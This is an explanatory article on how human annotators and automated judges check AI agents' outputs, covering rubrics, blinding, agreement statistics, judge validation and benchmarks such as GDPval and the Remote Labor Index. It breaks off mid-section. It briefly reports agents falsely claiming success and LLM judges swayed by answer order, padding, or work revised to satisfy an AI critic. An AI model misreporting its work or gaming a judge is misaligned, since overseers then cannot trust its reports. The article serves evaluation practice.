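# Human annotation as a check on the outputs of AI agents

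## What a human check of an agent's output consists of

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Agents do work that used to go to an analyst, a programmer or an assistant, and return a report, a code change, a spreadsheet or a message that the errand is done. In human annotation, people follow written instructions to judge whether each output meets the request, and record a verdict. Anyone who does this is an annotator, whatever their background. Software can also score outputs, and evaluations of agents typically use both annotators and software.

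*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) presents bookkeeping tasks built around invented companies and follows one of them from request to verdict. In that task, the agent has to reconcile a law firm's December ledger of client cost advances (money the firm spends for a client and expects back) with the firm's main accounts, and point out any costs in the wrong category. The agent has to find the evidence in the company's folders without a list of files.

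Muse-Spark-1.1, one of the models tested, spent 19 turns and 41 tool calls on this task. It listed the folders, opened the ledger workbook, filtered transactions by client matter and ran a short script over the accounts. The record of those steps is the trajectory (sometimes called a "transcript" or "trace"). The final response is what the agent returns at the end. Here, the agent reported that the ledger and accounts agree at zero and that three transactions worth $2,950 need a new label. It earned credit for this, but it missed a larger error that was central to the task, which was that $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees in the firm's expenses belonged among the advances.

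The response was scored against a rubric, a written list of 24 criteria, each of which the output meets or fails. One criterion requires the response to identify the attorneys' fees as a problem and another requires the $23,500 total. The response met 11 of the 24, or 45.8%. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, did the scoring. For each criterion, it received the request, the criterion and the final response, but not the trajectory, and returned "Met" or "Not Met" with a short explanation. Accounting experts had written the task, a model answer and the rubric beforehand. Three experts had also labelled every criterion in a sample of 120 outputs so that the team could pick a judge whose verdicts matched theirs. After the scoring, experts reviewed low-scoring trajectories to confirm that the agent, rather than the scoring, had gone wrong.

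Code can score an answer that is a number in a known cell. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a workbook that holds only inputs, instructions and questions, and asks for a complete financial model. Code decides pass or fail by comparing the agent's answers with stored ones and applying 19 other fixed rules. An LLM judge assesses the remaining 109 criteria, such as whether row labels are clear, because no fixed rule covers every acceptable layout. Finance experts then graded 12 of the finished workbooks by hand to check how well the judge had graded.

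A check can also examine the result of the agent's actions instead of its final response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of checking the database for a reservation when an agent reports that it has booked a flight. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to desktop software, using code to inspect the saved project files or the running application. An annotator who reads only the agent's final message could miss a false report of success.

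### Who judges, and for what purpose

Annotators vary widely in how much they know about what makes an output good. Crowd workers, who take small paid jobs through an online platform, usually have no background in the subject, so they suit questions that any careful reader can settle. Trained raters do annotation as part of their job. For example, the annotators for *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for tool-using agents, were full-time interns and employees whose roles include annotation.

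Professionals judge work from their own field. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with at least four years of experience in their occupation and an average of 14. The recruits went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

Researchers also judge outputs, mostly by reading trajectories, and they often find faults in the scoring. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench until a researcher noticed, among other problems, that the checker rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the scoring and tasks fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, it scored 95%.

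End users are the last group, and the only one that knows for certain what the request was for. They give feedback through thumbs-down clicks and bug reports, which are sparse, skewed towards severe failures and rarely include a reason.

The purpose of the check matters as much as who does it. When a team scores a benchmark, one wrong verdict does little harm because it is averaged with many others, and the ranking stays the same if errors fall evenly across the systems being tested. An audit covers outputs from an agent already in use, after most of them have reached users. For audits, Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week alongside the complaints. The sample has to be random if the team wants to estimate a failure rate, since complaints alone show which problems occurred but not how many outputs the agent produced in total.

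Approving an output before use differs in that one person judges one output, and a wrong "yes" takes effect at once. Second annotators and blinding are rare in this setting, and the reviewer is often the person who wants the work finished. Patwardhan and colleagues model approval as a loop in which an expert asks the model for the work, reviews the result, asks again if it falls short, and finally does the task alone if it still isn't good enough. Their estimate of the time saved leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, a large omission because catching those mistakes is much of the reason for having an approver. DeskCraft includes a version of this stage in its test. After the agent signals that it has finished, a simulated user can send a correction or a further request, and the agent has to continue from the work already on the screen.

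### Forms of judgement

A single pass-or-fail verdict is closest to the decision a user has to make, and it gives a pass rate that anyone can understand. But it doesn't show why an output failed, and each annotator has to decide how much a small defect matters. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, four annotators' agreement with an LLM judge ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on whole tasks, but only from 0.67 to 0.72 on single criteria, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The wider range on whole tasks may reflect differences in how annotators weighed defects, though some of it may be luck, because they graded different numbers of tasks, from 26 to 47 each.

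Rubrics split the verdict into parts small enough to argue about one at a time. They vary enormously in length. Benchek and colleagues average about 14 criteria per task, and *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests agents that write research reports, about 20. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the average is 71, and one task there, a two-sheet workbook on staff turnover that the agent must assemble from six input files, has 90. Benchek and colleagues hold every criterion to four requirements:

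- an annotator can grade it without looking at the other criteria;
- it contains one fact or judgement, so that a half-right answer does not lose credit for the half that is right;
- it covers only what the request asked for;
- it concerns the final answer and not the steps, with an acceptable range where rounding could differ.

In *LifeSearch*, experts also write units, dates and tolerances into the criteria, so whoever grades the report doesn't need to search the web.

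The weak point of a rubric is combining many small verdicts into an overall one. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion. Other benchmarks add up the weights of the criteria met, and the total can overstate the quality of the work. On MBABench-2.0, an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because so many criteria concern structure and format. One agent averaged a score of about 90 on that benchmark, although no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks.

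A long rubric catches problems that comparing answers would miss. In one of the harder MBABench-2.0 tasks, a single agent answered all 130 numerical questions correctly, but its workbook still failed because the agent had typed in the dates as fixed values and the workbook's model broke when key inputs changed substantially. Someone had to think of those criteria beforehand, and an error that no criterion covers does not count against the agent.

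Rating scales, such as 1 to 5, suit qualities like clarity that vary by degree and have no natural cut-off. A score doesn't determine whether to accept the output unless the instructions set a threshold, and people use the numbers differently. Two annotators rated the form of summaries for *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Whether that is good agreement depends on how large a difference in quality one point represents.

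In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. GDPval mainly uses this method. A professional gets the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which may come from a human expert, and ranks them. No one has to define "good enough", and style and layout count along with accuracy. However, a ranking doesn't show whether any of the outputs is acceptable. OpenAI asked further experts to rate outputs from its GPT-5 model that had lost to the human version, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were for bad or catastrophic work, and 23% put the model's version ahead, so a losing output was often still usable. An output can also win only because the alternative was worse, so a user learns little from a win about whether the work is good enough to use.

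### From instructions to adjudication

A sound protocol starts with the task, before any annotator sees an output. Anthropic's proposed standard is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. An audit of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench found that a task can fail this standard when the request asks for a script without saying where to put it but the tests look for it in one particular place, a mismatch that annotators cannot repair afterwards.

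The instructions also have to specify what annotators look at. Poeltl's experts saw the agent's workbook beside a correct solution. For *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, annotators read the trajectory as well as the answer, because one of their tasks was to label whether the agent had engaged with each requirement. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. That seems right for a workbook, but less clearly right for a task with side effects, since the final response may leave out something the agent did.

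Annotators then do a training round, in which they go through the rubric together, label practice items and discuss where their labels differ. The team rewrites any wording that caused a disagreement. The six annotators for *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on risk awareness in agents, agreed on the rubric and the label definitions before the main round of labelling, and the full definitions stayed on screen throughout.

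Blinding is another part of the check. An annotator who has seen the automated score or a colleague's label tends to move towards it, which inflates any later measure of agreement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of phone agents, hid the names of the models, the reference labels, the automated scores and the other expert's judgements. PersonaCUABench relied on an instruction not to read the judge's labels, which is weaker than hiding them. Even careful blinding can leave clues to a model's identity. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's outputs often used em dashes, Claude's were often written in the first person, and Grok's sometimes mentioned Grok by name.

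At least two people should then label each output without conferring. AURA-Eval used three per item. With a large pool, a team can also test the annotators. *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, had about 30 annotators per study label some 20 items each, and compared each person's labels with the majority label of the others on the same items. It left the LLM judge out of this test because dropping annotators who disagreed with the judge would have inflated the judge's agreement with the human labels.

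The last step is adjudication, which means settling a disagreement by discussion or through a further reviewer. Benchek and colleagues took the majority of three labels, which is quick and works when the dissenting annotator has made a mistake. In harder cases, it may outvote the only person who noticed the problem. In the phone-agent study, annotators could flag a case as ambiguous, and a third expert decided it. That team computed agreement from the independent labels before adjudicating. AURA-Eval also stored its final labels separately from the individual ones, and dropped eight of 251 items. If a team overwrites the original labels before measuring agreement, the figure will be high but won't show how often annotators agreed independently.

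### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict:

Pₒ = outputs with the same verdict ÷ all outputs

Its defect is that raters can agree by accident. If nearly every output is bad, two people who fail almost everything without reading it will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If rater A passes a share *a* of the outputs and rater B a share *b*, and their verdicts have nothing to do with each other, they will agree on a share

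Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

and kappa is the part of the remaining room that they actually fill:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs from a weak agent. Both pass 5, both fail 85, and they disagree on 10, with each rater passing five that the other fails. Each rater has passed 10 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, about 0.44. If each rater instead passes 50 outputs from a better agent, with the same 10 disagreements, chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.80.

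| | Each rater passes 10 of 100 | Each rater passes 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 5 | 45 |
| Both fail | 85 | 45 |
| Only A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The drop in kappa from 0.80 to 0.44 reflects a difference that percent agreement doesn't show. In the left-hand column, rater B confirms only five of the ten outputs that rater A passed, while in the right-hand column B confirms 45 of 50. That is a big difference for anyone who plans to act on a "pass". Some statisticians still treat the drop as a flaw in kappa, since the raters disagree equally often in both columns. This is called the kappa paradox, and *From Judgments to Issues* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing it in 1990.

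Studies with similar rates of agreement can have very different kappas. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether points made in peer reviews were correct. On the human-written points, they agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12. Annotators for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), who judged whether chatbot replies broke certain design rules, agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 83% for the scientists and about 51% for the chatbot study, which explains nearly all of the gap between the two kappas.

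Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that uses a different baseline for chance agreement. With two labels and an average pass rate *q*, the baseline is 2q(1 − q). For the weak agent this is 0.18, which raises the coefficient from 0.44 to about 0.88. The scientists' coefficient rises from 0.12 to 0.81. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on agreement statistics, cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement, because it models chance differently and so measures something else. The safest course is to print the counts, as in the table, rather than report whichever coefficient is larger, so that readers can compute what they like.

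Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also common. Researchers use Fleiss' kappa when more than two raters label the outputs and every output gets the same number of labels. They use Krippendorff's alpha when some labels are missing, or when the labels are ranks or numbers and small disagreements should count less than large ones. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, notes that the verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", have no universally accepted thresholds, and that reporting an estimate without a confidence interval overstates its precision. Typical values for agents' outputs vary widely by task. A high value does not prove the raters right, since two people given the same misleading instructions can make the same mistakes.

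### False passes and false fails

Once people have settled on reference labels for a set of outputs, they can use those labels to evaluate an automated scorer. A false pass is an output that the scorer passes but people labeled a fail, and a false fail is the reverse. Precision is the share of the scorer's passes that people also labeled a pass, and recall is the share of the outputs people labeled a pass that the scorer also passes.

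Benchek and colleagues compared their judge's marks with those of experts on 1,687 criteria. Both marked 799 criteria as met and 839 as not met. The judge made 28 false passes and 21 false fails. Its precision is therefore 96.6% (799 ÷ 827) and its recall 97.4% (799 ÷ 820), which are very good results for a language model applying an accountant's checklist.

However, precision, like kappa, depends on how common good outputs are. About half of those 1,687 criteria were met, and the judge wrongly passed 28 of the 867 that were not, or 3.2%. Suppose it kept the same error rates on 1,000 items of which only 50 deserved to pass. It would pass about 49 of the good ones and about 31 of the bad ones, and precision would drop to roughly 61%. A team that validates a scorer on a balanced sample and then uses it where good outputs are rare should expect a similar drop in precision.

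Readers also need to check which label a paper counts as "positive". For Poeltl and colleagues, a false positive is a violation that the judge reports and the experts don't see, so their false positive rate of 1.82% is a rate of false fails. The judge grades up to 109 criteria per workbook. With all 109, it would make about two false alarms on average, and if the errors are independent, a flawless workbook would have no false alarms only about 13.5% of the time. Requiring every criterion to pass would therefore reject most flawless workbooks, so the pass rule allows between one and three violations at each of four levels of importance. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that a flawless workbook then passes 94.6% of the time.

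The judge missed 11.1% of the violations that the experts found, and a rule that tolerates a few more lets some defective workbooks pass, so Poeltl and colleagues treat their pass rates as upper bounds. Both error rates are based on 1,152 verdicts from only 12 workbooks. Mistakes within one workbook are probably correlated, so the true uncertainty is wider than it would be for 1,152 independent verdicts.

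## The case for expert human judgement as the reference

Measuring an automated scorer's error rate requires a reference that is treated as correct. MBABench-2.0 used the finance experts' verdicts, so every disagreement between the automated judge and the experts counted as the judge's error. Some researchers defend this choice as more than a convenience, arguing that professional work has unwritten requirements, that it succeeds when the client accepts it, and that an automated scorer can only approximate the client's decision.

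The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI take this position furthest. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), their researchers Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested agents on 240 freelance projects, from architecture to audio editing. People judged every result because the researchers considered this evaluation beyond current automated systems. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI take a milder position. They offer an automated grader for GDPval, but they still recommend comparison by human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute. *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye, explains that the research institute Epoch AI holds AI to the standards it expects of human work on its own office tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

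The case for expert judgement is strongest for work that people have to look at, listen to or use to judge its quality, such as a floor plan, a video or a slide deck, and weakest for a number that code can compare with a stored answer. Code changes fall somewhere in between, since tests cover only part of what a project's maintainers want before they accept a change.

### Requirements nobody writes down

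Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but switched to a single overall judgement because, in their preliminary evaluations, a deliverable could satisfy the items on a project's rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. One of their projects requires a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, plus photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, rates the ring by the model Fable 5 as much better than earlier agents' work but still unprofessional because of its low-effort rounded prongs, a detail few clients would think to mention in a brief.

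GDPval gives a cruder example. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares, and nobody who requests a report specifies that it should have none. After seeing these errors, the researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate against human work rose by five percentage points. Once somebody notices a failure like this, they can write down the requirement it violated, and software may then be able to check it.

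The experts' reasons for their verdicts also weaken the argument. When they preferred the human's work to that of Claude, Gemini or Grok, the most common reason was that the model hadn't followed its instructions, which a checklist drawn from the request could often catch. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. The argument still holds in a narrower form. Nobody can list every requirement in advance, because new agents fail in ways that whoever wrote the list hasn't seen, and a competent reader has to notice each new kind of failure before a checklist can include it.

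GDPval may understate how much of what a task requires goes unwritten. Its graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the benchmark leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where in the files to find the data and what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests because it struggled to work out the missing context. Busy managers probably write requests more like the shortened ones.

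Epoch's tasks show the same gap between partial credit and acceptable work as MBABench-2.0. Hong and colleagues found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### How far experts agree on professional work

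GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each of its 44 occupations, and each task went through five human reviews on average. Experts graded the models on a published subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. In one GDPval task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a reservations manual that is "easy to follow" and "professionally branded". The request doesn't define either phrase, so the reader has to decide what they mean.

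Each model attempted every task three times. Three professionals from the relevant occupation then compared each attempt blind with a human expert's version. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model required at least roughly 2,000 hours of professional time.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a score *H*: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. The agreement between two graders on one piece of work is

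A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two identical verdicts count as full agreement, a tie against a win or a loss counts as half, and opposite verdicts count as none. The team averages these scores over pairs of graders and then over pieces of work. Average agreement was 70.8% among experts and 65.7% between experts and the automated grader.

Both figures should be compared with chance. Suppose two graders ignore the work and pick one of the three scores at random. Of the nine equally likely combinations, three are identical, four are half a point apart and two are a full point apart, so average agreement is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 9 = 5/9, or about 56%. The experts cover 34% of the distance from this baseline to perfect agreement, and the automated grader covers 23%. The gap of about five percentage points between the two original agreement figures is a third of the experts' margin over random choice.

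The agreement expected by chance also depends on how often a model wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in 12.5% of comparisons. If two graders each preferred it that often and never declared a tie, they would agree 78% of the time by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the less capable models, and attribute this to how easily graders can tell those models' work from a human's. Higher chance agreement probably explains some of the difference.

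Experts agree with one another only 70.8% of the time, so their judgement is a weak reference for a single piece of work. It is much more reliable for a model's average, because many of the individual disagreements cancel out over 1,980 comparisons. A scorer that always returned the middle verdict of a large panel would agree with individual experts at least as often as they agree with one another, so 70.8% is not a ceiling for software. OpenAI's grader currently agrees with experts less often than that.

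GDPval's blinding left some clues to a model's identity, and these could also have biased the experts. A professional who distrusts machine-made work could have marked it down, and one who admires a particular model could have graded its work too generously.

The automated grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when the work came from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own responses. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the agreement figures because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Better tools could fix that problem, but the lower agreement on OpenAI's stronger models is more serious because people consult a benchmark largely to compare the strongest models.

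### Acceptance by a reasonable client

A GDPval grader says which of two pieces of work is better. The Remote Labor Index asks whether a client would take the agent's version. Each project has a brief, input files and a deliverable by a human professional, who needed a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. The evaluator compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's and gives it one of three scores:

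1. a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work;
2. it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it;
3. the same as 2, and its overall quality is higher.

Three people judge independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

This standard ties the score to a decision that matters outside the evaluation, since clients pay freelancers for work they accept. It also keeps evaluators from being too strict, because they must forgive a minor flaw or missing non-critical component in the agent's version if the professional's version has the same one.

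However, the evaluators are trained workers and subject experts playing the part of the client, and they know only what the brief and files contain. A client can also accept work that later proves faulty. A floor plan with one wrong measurement might satisfy a reasonable client and still cause trouble for the builder. Mazeika and colleagues left out search-engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and work that requires contact with the client. Their definition therefore suits work whose faults are visible on delivery. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work.

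GPT-5 also performed very differently on the two benchmarks. Its work beat the professional's in 39% of GDPval comparisons, while evaluators for the Remote Labor Index accepted 1.7% of its deliverables. People judged the work against a professional's in both cases, so the choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. The Remote Labor Index is heavy on video, 3D modelling and design, and it excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects.

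Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a deliverable was acceptable. They could judge a project that took someone days this quickly because they had instructions to stop at the first critical flaw, and such flaws were easy to find. About 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos were far too short, including one that ran for 8 seconds when the brief called for 8 minutes.

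The evaluators agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time, which sounds far better than the 70.8% for GDPval. But the six agents in the original test had automation rates of only 0.8% to 2.5%. If two evaluators each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables, they would agree on

0.025² + 0.975² = 0.951

or 95.1% of them. At a pass rate of 0.8%, chance agreement would be 98.4%. The reported figure is slightly below both.

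This doesn't show that the evaluators were guessing. The automation rates include only passes that survived a majority vote and an audit of every pass, so individual evaluators must have passed more. If 94.4% is the share of pairs that agreed, the other 5.6% each had one pass and one fail, so the evaluators passed at least 2.8% of deliverables on average. The table shows what 94.4% agreement would mean at that minimum and at two higher rates, assuming both evaluators pass the same share.

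| Share each evaluator passes | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Passes that a second evaluator confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 | 0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

So the 94.4% agreement rate is good evidence that evaluators agreed about the many unacceptable deliverables, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would pick out the same deliverables as acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues had also tuned the evaluators' training for agreement, repeatedly revising the instructions and auditing the evaluators until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%.

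The audit of every pass guards against false passes. To check for false fails, two of the researchers judged one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the false-fail rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, more than twice the best agent's score. The original results firmly establish that agents failed most projects, but they are a much less precise measure of how many projects the agents completed.

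Evaluators also compared pairs of agents' deliverables, taking 17.4 minutes on average. They could prefer either deliverable or call them equal, and they gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They chose opposite sides only 5.9% of the time, against 22% by chance. GDPval's formula would give half credit for the remaining 37.2%, which brings agreement to about 75%, a little above the GDPval experts. This doesn't show that either group is more reliable, because the tasks differ and frequent ties would raise the figure. But much of the apparent difference between 94.4%, 70.8% and 56.9% comes from the question asked and the formula used to measure agreement.

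### Human verdicts on stronger agents

Human-graded scores on both benchmarks have since risen sharply. The best model in the original GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. On a poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%. Both figures include ties. Epoch AI points out that the public leaderboard also reports a rate for wins alone. Scores on GDPval-AA, a variant judged by a language model, are a separate series. Once models win most comparisons, the professional's version is usually no longer the better one, but professionals can still judge. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverable in these comparisons with the work of increasingly strong models.

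In its July update, the Center for AI Safety reported automation rates on the Remote Labor Index of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.17%. The newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the 240 projects. According to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), the rate would have been 14.6% even if every missing project had failed.

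Mazeika and colleagues had predicted that evaluators would agree less often on acceptance as deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations to counter this. The July results could have tested the prediction, but the Center for AI Safety published no new agreement figure with them. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page listed the new scores beside the original agreement figure of 94.4%.

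A fall in percent agreement would be hard to interpret. If each evaluator passes 15.8% of deliverables, chance agreement drops to 73%. Evaluators with a kappa of 0.41 would then agree 84% of the time, down ten points from 94.4%, without having become worse at the job. If they still agreed 94.4% of the time, their kappa would be 0.79, which would be real evidence that they recognise acceptable work. GDPval's experts did agree less on stronger models, as predicted, but the same arithmetic affects that comparison.

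The July update also tested whether software could replace the evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from a frontier agent that opens and inspects both deliverables in the relevant applications, then decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The team set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied the judge to two newer models.

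| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the newer models' success by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its scores would help a team choose the better agent but would badly mislead anyone estimating how much work an agent can take over.

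The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to the difficulty of inspecting the work. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive render made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the geometry, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

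The overestimate may also have another cause. The newer models worked in a loop with a critic, a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Work revised to satisfy one AI reviewer may well be more likely to satisfy another, regardless of what a client would think of it. If so, part of the overestimate comes from how the team ran the agents, not from the models' greater ability. Scoring the same models without the critic would separate the two explanations.

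Because of this overestimate, it is important to know who graded any later score. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports a comparison Anthropic published in November, in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, but does not specify whether people judged the deliverables. If they did, auditing every pass now takes much more work, because a rate of 2.5% on 240 projects means six successes to re-examine and 41.3% means about 99. Many of those 99 presumably lack the glaring faults that made the early verdicts quick.

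## The case for automated scoring, with people validating the scorer

Auditing 99 accepted deliverables by hand is slow, but a team can manage it once for a published result. Someone developing an agent, however, needs scores after every change to its instructions, tools or training. Many researchers therefore let software score every run, and have people write the criteria and check that the scorer applies them as a person would. These researchers argue that automated scorers are cheap, fast and repeatable, and often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

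The *MKA* team at Google DeepMind, for example, tested how much an agent depends on looking at images by running Gemini 4 Carbon on all 200 tasks with and without an image-viewing tool. Without the tool, the score fell by 4.6 percentage points. Each run had 14,284 criteria to grade. Even at a minute per criterion, experts would have needed about 480 hours to grade both runs of this one experiment on one model.

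### From chatbot answers to finished files

The argument took its present form in 2023, when chatbots were giving answers too open-ended to check against a stored answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 multi-turn questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra and asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two chatbots' answers or call a tie. They checked its picks against about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. With ties set aside, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and about as often as people agreed with one another.

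The same study found several ways to mislead a judge. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. In the rest, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list in 91% of cases. On maths, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. To counter the order effect, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Giving GPT-4 a reference solution for the maths problems cut the failures from 14 to 3.

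Benchmarks for agents now rely heavily on that second remedy, since an expert's rubric gives the judge the right answer. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking agents' work, lists the graders of five recent benchmarks of office and coding tasks. Three use rubrics, one combines several kinds of check, and one recalculates the agent's workbook and compares the results. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes two more, one using code and the other using both code and a model's judgement. Experts still do a lot of work for these benchmarks, mostly before the agent starts.

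### Validating a judge

A judge's scores mean little until somebody has compared them with people's. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Experts write the rubric and a few example verdicts.
2. The team draws a random set of outputs, and two or three annotators label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The judge scores the same outputs, and the team compares it with each annotator separately and then with the majority.
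4. Someone reads every disagreement and decides whether the judge, the annotator or the wording of the rubric caused it.
5. The team rewrites the rubric or the judge's instructions and runs the comparison again.
6. When the changes stop helping, the team freezes everything and measures agreement once more, on fresh labels that played no part in the earlier steps.

Step 3 needs both comparisons because measuring agreement only with the majority makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose three annotators each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of outputs, but their majority is right 97% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time agrees with that majority on about 88% of outputs, so it looks six points better than an annotator even though it is equally accurate. Compared with the annotators one at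 a time, it would agree on 82% of outputs, the same rate at which they agree with each other.

Reading the disagreements can reveal a gap in the rubric itself. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a guide from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives an example from a benchmark built by the legal AI company Harvey. Harvey asked human experts to choose between pairs of responses. When both responses were otherwise comprehensive, hallucinations were a main reason for the experts' choice, such as content attributed to a document that doesn't contain it. The benchmark's headline score had counted only how many criteria a response met. The new version also checks every response against the source documents and gives zero to any task with a material hallucination.

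The labels from step 2 can no longer give an unbiased figure, because the team has kept whichever changes happened to raise agreement with them. Step 6 therefore uses fresh labels, though teams are often tempted to skip it because of the cost. Suppose 20 versions of a judge's instructions would all agree with people 85% of the time in the long run. On 100 labelled outputs, luck alone moves each version's result by three or four points either way. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically score about 91%, which overstates the judge's agreement with people by six points. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a team that rewrites its rubric around particular outputs in the set can inflate the figure further.

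### Choosing which outputs to label

A random sample of 25 or 50 outputs can give a misleading picture of a judge by chance. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to pick a more representative sample by using other language models as stand-ins for the annotators.

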